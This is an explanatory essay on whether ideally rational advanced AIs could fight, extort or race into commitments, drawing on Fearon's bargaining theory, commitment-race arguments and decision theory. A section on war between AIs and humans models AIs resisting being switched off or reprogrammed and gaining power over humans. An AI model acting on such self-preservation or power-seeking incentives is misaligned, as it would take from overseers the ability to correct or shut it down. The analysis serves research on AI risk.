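# Idealized Rationality in Arguments about Conflict Between Advanced AI Systems

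## What the arguments assume about AI agents

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI warn that future systems could fight one another, extort one another, or take power from humans altogether. Many of the arguments behind these warnings come from economics and game theory, and they assume an idealized agent with fixed goals and sound beliefs that always picks the action that serves its goals best. Training does not guarantee that real AI systems will be like this, which raises the question of which warnings about AI conflict still hold if future AIs are not ideally rational.

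The assumptions about AI agents differ among four kinds of argument. Bargaining-failure arguments hold that two AIs could fight over something they could have divided, because each hides its strength or neither can trust the other's promises (the political scientist James Fearon explained wars between states this way). In a commitment race, each AI gains by binding itself to a demand before it learns what the other has done, and the two can lock in demands that cannot both be met. In extortion, one AI backs a demand with a threat that it would rather not carry out. In a takeover, a single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and uses it to get its way.

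"Conflict" has a narrower meaning in work on AI bargaining than in everyday speech. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that every agent involved likes less than some other available outcome. (An AGI is an AI system with roughly human abilities or better in all areas.) Suppose two companies' AI systems go to court over $10 million and each spends $2 million on the case. The winner gains $8 million and the loser loses $2 million. Both would have done better with a settlement of $9 million to $1 million, so the lawsuit counts as costly conflict. A fight that one side prefers to any settlement falls outside the definition, however much damage it does to the other side or to bystanders.

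Usage varies. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, "conflict" covers any failure to cooperate among agents whose aims differ but overlap, while "miscoordination" is a separate category for agents with identical aims. Clifton also uses "miscoordination" for rivals who wrongly guess what the other will demand.

### The expected-utility maximizer

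Writers on AI conflict who call an agent rational often have something quite definite in mind. Clifton, for one, treats "rational and intelligent" actors as expected-utility maximizers. An expected-utility maximizer gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, if the agent does A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes *o*.

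The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected utility maximizer takes it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the maximizer leaves it. The theory therefore requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, not just a ranking.

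Where would such numbers come from? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this in the 1940s. They began with an agent's preferences between lotteries, that is, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that if the preferences satisfy four axioms, and only then, there is a utility function that the agent's choices maximize in expectation. The agent need not calculate anything. Its choices only have to look as if it did. These are the axioms, with examples mostly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*:

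- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone with no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach sixty violates it.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. A buyer who picks car B over A for speed, C over B for safety and then A over C for looks violates it.
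- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain, which is the kind of trade-off that continuity requires.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options does not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin flip for tea to a coin flip for coffee.

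All four axioms have critics. The best-known violation of independence comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest. Many of them now choose the $2,500. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those 66 pay the same under either option, so independence requires people to choose the same way both times. The people who switch don't seem irrational, and many of them stand by their answers.

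Allais's case is one of a larger group of challenges to the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) discusses four major ones: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. So on some philosophers' views, an agent could violate the axioms and still be sensible.

The axioms also don't require an agent to be selfish or greedy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs that would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI can still be an expected-utility maximizer. If its utility is the square root of the money, the sure $40 is worth about 6.3 and the gamble is worth 5. Someone who knows that an AI maximizes expected utility, but not what it values, can predict very little about what it will do.

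### Five assumptions under one word

Consistency of this kind, often called coherence in the field, is one of five separate things that "rational" can mean in arguments about AI conflict. The others are accurate beliefs about the world, accurate expectations about what other agents will do, the ability to bind oneself, and a single long-lasting goal. An agent can have some of these without the others, though they are easy to confuse because a very capable agent might well have all five.

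An agent can maximize expected utility without having accurate beliefs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for situations in which the agent is not given the probabilities. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, its choices alone reveal a single set of probabilities on which it acts. The axioms do not require those probabilities to be correct. An AI that is 95% sure of winning a war it will certainly lose, and attacks for this reason, may still be maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as "a minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside whether the agent's beliefs are reasonable.

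In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, from price to color, and assigned each side its own utility function. They ran a hundred negotiations in each of four conditions, in which neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The informed models identified those priorities accurately and early in their reasoning but gained little from doing so. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one. The final deals followed the first price named much more closely than they followed the utilities.

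Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 had accurate beliefs about what their opponents wanted but failed to use them to their own advantage. The researchers supplied the utilities, though, so the experiment tested how well a model maximizes a goal it is given. A model could fail that test and still have consistent preferences of its own. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better.

The arguments also require agents to have accurate expectations about other players, which is probably the requirement that readers of game theory are most likely to overlook. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is the best response to what the others actually do. Rationality alone isn't enough for players to reach one, though game theorists often predict that rational players will. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger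 (1995) begin by observing that players are in equilibrium if each is rational, knows its own payoffs, and knows what the others are choosing. By "rational" they mean only that a player maximizes utility given its beliefs. Knowing the others' choices is a separate condition, and a demanding one for players who choose at the same moment.

Rational players can fail to coordinate when their beliefs about each other are wrong, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) shows. Ann and Bob each pick one of two options. If both pick the good one, each gets 2; if both pick the mediocre one, each gets 1; if they differ, each gets 0. Ann is certain that Bob will pick the mediocre option, so she picks it too. Bob is certain that Ann will pick the good one, so he picks that. Each makes the best choice given their belief, but both beliefs are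 wrong, so each gets 0.

AI systems can fail in the same way even when they have the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. Cars move right for an emergency vehicle under the American conventions and left under the Indian ones. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

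Some arguments justify equilibrium from weaker assumptions, but they have limits that matter here. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, give such an argument for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Their argument relies on such games nearly always having exactly one equilibrium. Conflict in Clifton's sense cannot occur in a zero-sum game, because no outcome is worse for both sides than another. Bargaining problems typically have many equilibria, and two bargainers can each aim for a different one. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, calls equilibrium a very strong condition for AI bargainers because they could choose from such a wide range of strategies that each would remain seriously uncertain about the other's.

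Agents are better placed to reach equilibrium when they interact repeatedly. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents who learn to predict their opponents from past play, and respond well to those predictions, should move toward equilibrium over time. The argument covers off-the-shelf reasoning models, which the paper explicitly does not treat as expected-utility maximizers. An agent can therefore get close to equilibrium without being the ideal agent of decision theory. However, powerful AIs may not get much practice before a high-stakes dispute.

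The ability to bind oneself is a separate assumption and has little to do with good reasoning. Two players can have consistent preferences, true beliefs and correct expectations about each other and still do badly if they can't bind themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners would both do better if both kept silent, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray. They would sign an enforceable contract to keep silent if they could, but they have no way to make a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect the maker to carry out. AIs may be more able to make such commitments than people are. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic failures of cooperation between AIs, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that the other side can audit.

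An agent doesn't need to be rational to make a credible commitment. A script that publishes a stolen file unless a payment arrives by Friday is a credible threat, even though the script has no preferences. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that two AIs can make fully credible commitments, but not that they maximize expected utility, have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments, or end up in a Nash equilibrium.

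The remaining assumption is that the agent has a single lasting goal, which makes it a long-horizon optimizer that steers many actions over a long time toward the same end. The four axioms don't require this. A chess program whose only goal is to win its current game can satisfy all of them and have no reason to plan beyond that game. A person can also pursue a long-term goal without satisfying the axioms, such as by spending thirty years building a company while choosing inconsistently between Allais's lotteries.

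### Learned agents

Engineers could in principle write an agent with an explicit utility function and a rule for maximizing it, and anyone could then find its goal by reading the program. Current concern centers on learned agents, whose behavior comes from training on data and rewards. The code of a large language model mostly describes how to multiply huge tables of numbers. Training adjusts these billions of numbers a little at a time until the outputs score well, and the resulting system's goals are not written anywhere in the code.

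The training reward is only weak evidence of an agent's goals, because different goals can produce the same behavior in training. Suppose a company rewards a negotiating agent for deals that human graders like. The agent might come to pursue good deals or the graders' approval, and its behavior would differ only where the two conflict. It might also have no stable goal, just a collection of habits that were rewarded in training.

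Inspecting an AI system's internals helps less than one might hope. Researchers have traced some facts and some actions to particular parts of a network, but according to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), it is plausible that language-model agents hold task-relevant information in internal representations that are neither directly visible nor interpretable from the model's parameters. This point about information extends fairly easily to goals, and it affects bargaining as well as oversight. Clifton asks how hard it would be for an agent with an explicitly specified utility function to prove to a rival how much it minds fighting, but a learned agent has no such function to show.

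The same paper nonetheless makes a case for modeling these agents as utility maximizers. It argues that because developers train and deploy them to optimize objective functions, the model may fit them better than it fits people. The model seems reasonable as a simplification for studying incentives, but the argument is weak evidence about any particular system. Optimizing for an objective can produce an agent that pursues something else, or that pursues the objective only in situations like the ones it trained on.

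## The case that ideally rational AIs could still fight

Future AIs that maximize expected utility and reason correctly from the evidence they have could still fight one another. This is puzzling, because fighting destroys things that both sides could have kept. Political scientists have long faced the same puzzle about states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that most accounts of war don't answer the hard question of why the two sides don't settle beforehand and avoid the losses.

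An example shows why a settlement should exist. Two AIs, A and B, both want a resource worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, A wins with probability 0.6, and the fight costs each side 10. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. So A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to a fight. The width of this bargaining range, 20, equals the combined cost of fighting.

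The current division of the resource doesn't change this. If A holds only 30 today, it would rather fight than accept that share, but B would rather hand over another 20 or 30 than fight. So the fact that one side expected to gain from a war isn't enough to explain it.

Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result: there is some true probability that each side would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the two can divide the prize finely enough to reach a split inside the bargaining range. Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, points to another assumption, that peace is free. If each side has to pay for a large army every year to deter the other, a war that removes the rival might be cheaper in the long run, and the bargaining range can disappear.

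### Hidden information

Now suppose A doesn't know how much a fight would cost B. The cost may be 10, as before, or 30. If it is 30, B expects only 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 from fighting, so it would accept a deal in which A takes 90.

Assuming B accepts when it is indifferent, A has two sensible demands. If A demands 70, both types of B accept, so A gets 70. If A demands 90, a high-cost B accepts but a low-cost B fights, which leaves A with 50 on average. If q is the probability that B has the high cost, demanding 90 is worth 90q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 40q to A, which exceeds 70 when q is above one half. If q is 0.6, A expects 74 from the larger demand and accepts a 40% risk of war to get it. A's choice is rational, but if war comes, A gets 50 and B gets 30 on average, and both would have done better with a split of 60 for A and 40 for B.

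A low-cost B can't convince A just by saying that it is willing to fight, because a high-cost B would say the same thing if passing for low-cost raised its share from 10 to 30. Fearon proves more generally that when announcements don't themselves affect payoffs and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Actions such as mobilizing troops are more convincing than words because they raise the danger of war, which a bluffer might not dare to do.

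The hidden fact can also be military strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of its own army's quality. It could have corrected the Russians' estimate only by revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely.

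This part of the argument relies on a stricter notion of rationality than expected-utility maximization. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational agents with the same information must reach the same estimate of who would win, so any disagreement about the odds must come from information that one side has and the other lacks. Expected-utility maximizers needn't meet that standard, so two of them could look at identical evidence, each be sure of winning, and fight. Fearon would exclude this case as a failure of rationality, but a looser definition of "rational" would count it as another way for rational agents to fight.

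### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two AIs could know everything about each other and still fail to settle. Suppose A and B will divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. A is growing stronger. It would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.8 next year, and both know this. Each side also loses 10 in a war, whoever wins.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, A can offer it next year only what it would expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Even if A lets B have the whole 100 this year, B ends up with 110, so B attacks. A expects only 50 from this war, so a two-year deal that gives A 60 and B 140 would be better for both. But the deal requires A to leave B at least 40 next year, when B would accept 10, and nobody can enforce it.

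Fearon uses this kind of model to explain preventive war. The declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear a future attack. The rising side can sometimes benefit from giving up some of its future strength. In the example, if A kept its chance of winning next year below 0.6 and conceded everything this year, B would rather wait than attack.

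A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked by surprise but only 0.5 if B did. A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 40, which together exceed the prize. There are still deals that both prefer to war, but at least one side would have a reason to break any such deal. Fearon thinks that pure cases of this are rare, and that first-strike advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of stable settlements.

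He also considers prizes that nobody can split, such as a throne, but finds this explanation weaker because the sides could usually compensate each other or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems and that indivisibility isn't a separate cause. This seems right to me for lotteries. The loser of the draw can still choose to fight, so a lottery only helps if both sides can bind themselves to its result.

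### From states to AIs

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply this analysis to AGIs in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They keep hidden information and the inability to commit as causes of costly conflict and add miscoordination, which Fearon leaves out because he looks only at cases where the two sides are in equilibrium.

Return to the simplest example, where both sides know that A's share must fall between 50 and 70. Suppose each side must bind itself to a demand before it learns the other's. A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will accept a split of 68 to 32. Demanding 68 is then worth 0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 50 = 66.2 to A, far more than a cautious demand of 52. B is just as optimistic about a demand of 48, which is worth 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 30 = 46.2 to it, against 32 for a cautious one. The demands add up to 116, so they fight. Neither side has hidden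 its strength or broken a promise, and each has maximized expected utility given what it believed. What they lacked was accurate expectations about each other. (When agents also hurry to bind themselves first, the result is a commitment race.)

Clifton argues informally that the list of causes is complete for expected-utility maximizers, apart from some implausible cases, such as an agent that refuses to cooperate because it suspects that its rival punishes cooperators. The argument uses a 2010 theorem by Ehud Kalai and colleagues. If players know everything relevant about one another, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can draw lots together, then any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone can be reached in equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the players must lack information, the power to commit, or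 a way to randomize together. If an efficient equilibrium exists and they still fight, they have either settled on a wasteful one or failed to reach any equilibrium. The list does seem to need an extra assumption, though, because two maximizers who have no private information but start from different beliefs about who would win don't fit neatly under any of the causes.

The fights described so far are ones that both sides regret. An AI might instead have conflict-prone preferences, which make fighting seem less bad to it. Clifton gives spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk as examples. Suppose A counts every point B gets as a point lost. War is then worth 50 − 30 = 20 to A, so A won't settle for less than 60, which is worth 60 − 40 = 20. The bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to 60–70. If B is equally spiteful, the only deal left gives A exactly 60, and a small error by either side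 rules it out. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything below its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferred settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to.

An agent with such preferences can still be perfectly coherent. Clifton thinks extreme versions, in which the agent loses nothing by fighting, are quite unlikely. Milder versions could arise if training rewards an AI for beating its opponents rather than for doing well, much as evolution can favor spite, or if an AI learns its values from people and copies their biases too.

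### Whether better technology would remove the causes

Unlike states, AIs might be able to let rivals inspect their minds. An AI could make copies of itself and let a rival examine them until the rival understood how willing the AI was to fight and what commitments it had made. Two AIs could also jointly build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, so that neither has to trust the other to honor it.

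The simplest version involves programs that read each other's code. Suppose both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and betrays otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then betray. However, two versions of this program that differ by one character would betray each other, even if the difference didn't affect how they behave. A more robust program cooperates with some small probability regardless of its opponent, and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it.

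The ability to prove things would often be enough to deal with hidden information. In the earlier example, a low-cost B could prove its cost in return for a slightly better deal than war. A would then infer that a B offering no proof had a high cost, and nothing would stay hidden. But a proof can also reveal something that a rival could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army is either weak or strong, and which has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Inspectors checking the army would also find the vulnerable point, and the rival could then attack it. So a strong country may refuse inspection, and if its rival is confident enough that the country is weak, they go to war.

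Their solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its information only to a counterpart that has bound itself to an agreed outcome. They prove that when agents can do this, every efficient outcome that gives each agent at least the payoff the others could hold it down to can be reached in equilibrium. They suggest that each AI could put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report back only what the agreement permits. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents.

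The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the players would pick it, because many wasteful outcomes are equilibria too. DiGiovanni and Clifton also state that neither current AI systems nor human institutions meet the theorem's practical demands. An AI would have to prove that the code it shows is the code it actually runs. If its commitments are encoded in a neural network's weights, a rival AI from another company might not be able to read them unless the developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise notes that commitments may be impractical if they require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Even full transparency may not be enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents that read each other's code produced unstable outcomes.

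Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fail to use these tools. The first is early competitive pressure, because an AI that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall behind a rival that doesn't if the work takes a long time. Second, AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or make sense of another system's internals, and in that period they would be little better than humans at making deals. Third, there may be permanent limits, since the only way to find out how hard a very complex civilization would fight might be to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

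Partial improvements in transparency and commitment could increase conflict before complete ones reduce it, because an AI that can make threats more credibly may make more of them. Transparency and commitment also do not solve miscoordination, because an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows what others have committed to. Clifton suggests a partial fix, in which agents agree in advance to hold a second round of bargaining if their demands clash, and a third if necessary.

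### War between AIs and humans

AIs that could inspect one another might have no such arrangement with people. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. The restriction on power matters because a much stronger side may lose little by fighting. In the first example, if A were certain to win but would still lose 10 by fighting, it would accept anything above 90, so B could keep a little. As A's losses fall toward zero, so does the amount B can keep. Goldstein compares the extreme case to people stepping on anthills, where models of bargaining no longer apply.

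He argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong in this case. The most obvious is shifting power, because AI abilities tend to grow with more data and computing power, may jump suddenly, and could grow faster once AIs improve AIs. Humans would then be in B's position in the two-year example, facing a rival that can't credibly promise to stay moderate. Some likely disputes are about power itself. If humans and AIs bargain over whether humans can switch the AIs off, or whether the AIs may improve themselves, any compromise makes one side stronger in the next round.

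Information would also be poor. Tests of AI systems don't translate into odds of winning a war, there is no history of such wars to learn from, and nobody can read an AI's plans from its internals. Goldstein adds that humans and AIs may analyze the same data differently, and that many people may be overconfident because they can't imagine AIs as real opponents. Both points are plausible, but they don't fit Goldstein's assumption that both sides act rationally, at least by Fearon's standard. Fearon attributes different conclusions from the same data to limited reasoning ability. The argument from shifting power avoids this problem, since it holds even if both sides know everything.

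Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit. In his model, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit itself if it expects the other to, and fight without limits otherwise. Human enemies often reach the better outcome by settling on obvious limits, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centers may sit inside human cities. Fearon doubted that two states would struggle with a problem of pure coordination, since they could just talk. Goldstein in effect replies that talking works less well when the two sides have no comparable targets to spare.

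*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a separate article Goldstein wrote with the legal scholar Peter Salib, models the starting point as a Prisoner's Dilemma. It argues that an AI company has good reason to switch off or reprogram an AI with the wrong goals and the AI has good reason to resist, so each side does best by disabling the other for good. A treaty wouldn't help, because the disabled side couldn't enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make ordinary contracts, so that both sides would lose long-term profitable trade if they fought. This remedy relies on the AIs caring about the future. An AI with no goals beyond its current task would have little to lose from ending the trade, although it would also have less reason to resist being switched off.

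### Possibility and frequency

The argument that AIs could fight is harder to dismiss if it assumes they are ideally rational, even though real AIs may not be. Describing capable agents that make no errors and still fight is enough to refute the optimistic claim that conflict comes from stupidity, and that sufficiently capable AIs would therefore avoid any fight that was bad for both of them. Goldstein calls his own version a "worst-case scenario" because war may come even if both sides play their best strategies.

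Fearon had a similar aim. He argued that nobody could judge how much irrational causes of war matter without first knowing what rational states would do. He did not think that leaders are perfectly rational or that irrational causes matter less. His analysis gave him some reason to suspect that limited reasoning matters a lot. Rational leaders should become less confident of victory when an enemy refuses to back down, and he knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way.

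But these arguments show only that such wars are possible, not how often the conditions for them hold. Fearon accepts the objection that hidden information and the lack of an enforcer are always present between states, so they can't by themselves explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

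In the example with two types of B, the risk of war depends heavily on the numbers. If A thinks the chance of a high-cost B is 49%, it demands 70 and there is no risk of war. At 51% it demands 90, and the risk is 49%. If war would cost A 50 instead of 10, A would need to be more than 75% sure of facing a high-cost B before it demanded 90. Predicting how often AIs would fight requires knowing what they believe about each other, what war would cost them and how well they can make binding promises, none of which follows from the assumption that they are rational.

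## Commitment races and extortion: what they require of the agents

The ability to make binding promises would let AIs settle some disputes that states can't. It could also cause conflicts, because an agent that can bind itself to a fair deal can just as easily bind itself to a greedy one, and may gain by doing so before its rival does. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that AIs able to rewrite themselves might rush into commitments that turn out disastrously for everyone.

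### The race

Two AIs have to divide 100. Each can wait and negotiate, or lock in a demand for 60 that it can never take back. If both wait, they get 50 each. If only one locks in, the other sees this and accepts 40, since a fight would be worse. If both lock in, their demands add up to 120, so they fight and each ends up with 10.

Let p be one agent's estimate of the probability that the other will lock in. Locking in is worth 60(1 − p) + 10p = 60 − 50p, and waiting is worth 50(1 − p) + 40p = 50 − 10p, so locking in is better whenever p is below 0.25. If each agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will lock in, each expects 55 from locking in and 49 from waiting, so both lock in and get 10 each.

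Both agents maximized expected utility correctly, but their expectations about each other were inaccurate. With accurate expectations, they would rarely or never collide. In two of this game's Nash equilibria, one agent locks in and the other waits. In the third, each locks in with probability 0.25, so they collide one time in sixteen.

Larger demands make the problem worse. If the available demand is 80, which leaves a waiting agent only 20, locking in is the better choice whenever p is below 0.75, because the winner gets more and the agent that comes second gets less, while fighting is no worse than before.

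An agent that discovers its rival's lock-in does best to accept 40, and a rival that expects this reaction has a strong reason to lock in. Each agent would therefore like to bind itself before it knows much about the other. Kokotajlo adds that committing "first" mainly means committing before learning of the other's commitment, rather than earlier in time, so two AIs that have never met could race if each can predict the other.

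His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. He describes them as bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation often restrains them, as when a child who expects more bullying tomorrow won't hand over today's lunch money, but it may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

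Kokotajlo's concept of a consequentialist is narrower than that of an expected-utility maximizer. A maximizer can place a low value on outcomes in which an aggressor profits, so it may prefer fighting to accepting 40. Such agents make racing less attractive. In the example, if more than 20% of waiting agents would fight rather than yield, an agent does worse on average by locking in than by waiting, even against a rival that is certain to wait.

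However, two agents that both refuse to be bullied can still end up in conflict if they disagree about what bullying is. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide early on to punish bullies heavily. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they go to war.

These two standards can give very different results. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, both get nothing if they fight, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. Economists have defended both rules with reasonable axioms. If A adopts the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B the Nash solution, each will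 regard the other's honest request as attempted extortion.

One objection is that a clever AI could foresee a disastrous commitment and choose a better one. Kokotajlo replies that agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing early, so they may commit while still ignorant. He describes his claims as strong but "weakly held," and he doesn't say that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

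### Updateless choice as cause and cure

Much of the disagreement about commitment races concerns updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they received their current information. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, illustrates the idea with a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

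Before the toss, an agent would bind itself to pay, because with a perfect predictor the policy is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. Once the coin lands heads, an ordinary agent sees nothing to gain and keeps its money. An updateless agent pays even without a prior promise. With these sums, paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

Kokotajlo thinks that this way of choosing could start a race, since an agent that becomes updateless in effect makes many commitments at once, based on what it believes at the time. Suppose an agent does this while it thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival will lock in, and a firm demand for 60 looks best to it. If it later learns that the rival has locked in too, it may still refuse to back down, because by its original beliefs a policy of backing down would have encouraged the rival's demand.

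The argument that updatelessness solves commitment races starts from the same property. An agent that can always act as its earlier self would have wanted doesn't need to rush to commit, because it can think for as long as it likes before working out what it should have committed to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who developed a decision theory of this general kind, expects sufficiently smart agents to avoid these races. In the example, an agent following his approach would accept a demand for 60 with a probability just under 0.8. The demander then expects slightly less than 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, so it does no better than if it had asked for half, however early it made its commitment. But against a rival that has already committed to its demand, the agent gets about 34 on average, when it could have had 40 by yielding.

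In a reply to Soto, Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that updateless agents are afraid to learn things. He argued that such an agent can learn anything, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted.

Soto agrees with this but doesn't think it solves the problem, because the agent must still decide in advance which information its actions will depend on. Letting its demand depend on the rival's avoids fights but makes the agent easier to exploit, while ignoring the rival's demand protects it from exploitation but risks a fight. No rule for making this choice is best for every agent, because the best choice depends on what the agent believes about others at the start. An agent that starts out sure that others will yield may choose a policy of ignoring the evidence that would have corrected it. So an updateless agent's policy carries over the errors in its starting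 beliefs, and two agents with different starting beliefs can choose policies that bring them into conflict.

This argument seems right, and it implies that Yudkowsky's hope requires agents to have accurate beliefs about other agents. An updateless agent is perfectly consistent over time but can still be wrong about them. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have beliefs accurate enough that this hardly matters.

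Soto puts the chance that most superintelligences could easily avoid commitment races at under 50%, because the task gets harder as the agents get smarter. Greater ability makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of yourself. Smarter agents find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* similarly argues that superintelligence on both sides would not have guaranteed that Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided the Cuban Missile Crisis, because picking the same settlement out of many acceptable ones is largely a separate matter from bargaining skill.

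DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that the rule of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness ends commitment races only if nearly all other agents adopt it or adjust their demands to it. But an agent that follows the rule refuses to adjust its own policy to a greedy rival, and the rival may refuse for the same reason. A shared decision theory would not guarantee compatible demands either, since two agents could agree on the theory and still model the dispute differently. DiGiovanni nonetheless expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than a hawkish one.

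### Removing the assumptions one at a time

Suppose first that the AIs can't bind themselves. Each can then back down from a demand for 60. If both make that demand, each still prefers 40 to a fight worth 10. The race in its pure form disappears, but each AI holds out in the hope that the other will yield first. Hidden information or shifting power can still start fights.

Humans are in roughly this position, which may be one reason commitment races are uncommon among them. Kokotajlo mentions Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, who devotes his life to revenge only because a man murdered his father. An AI might acquire the same resolve by altering its code.

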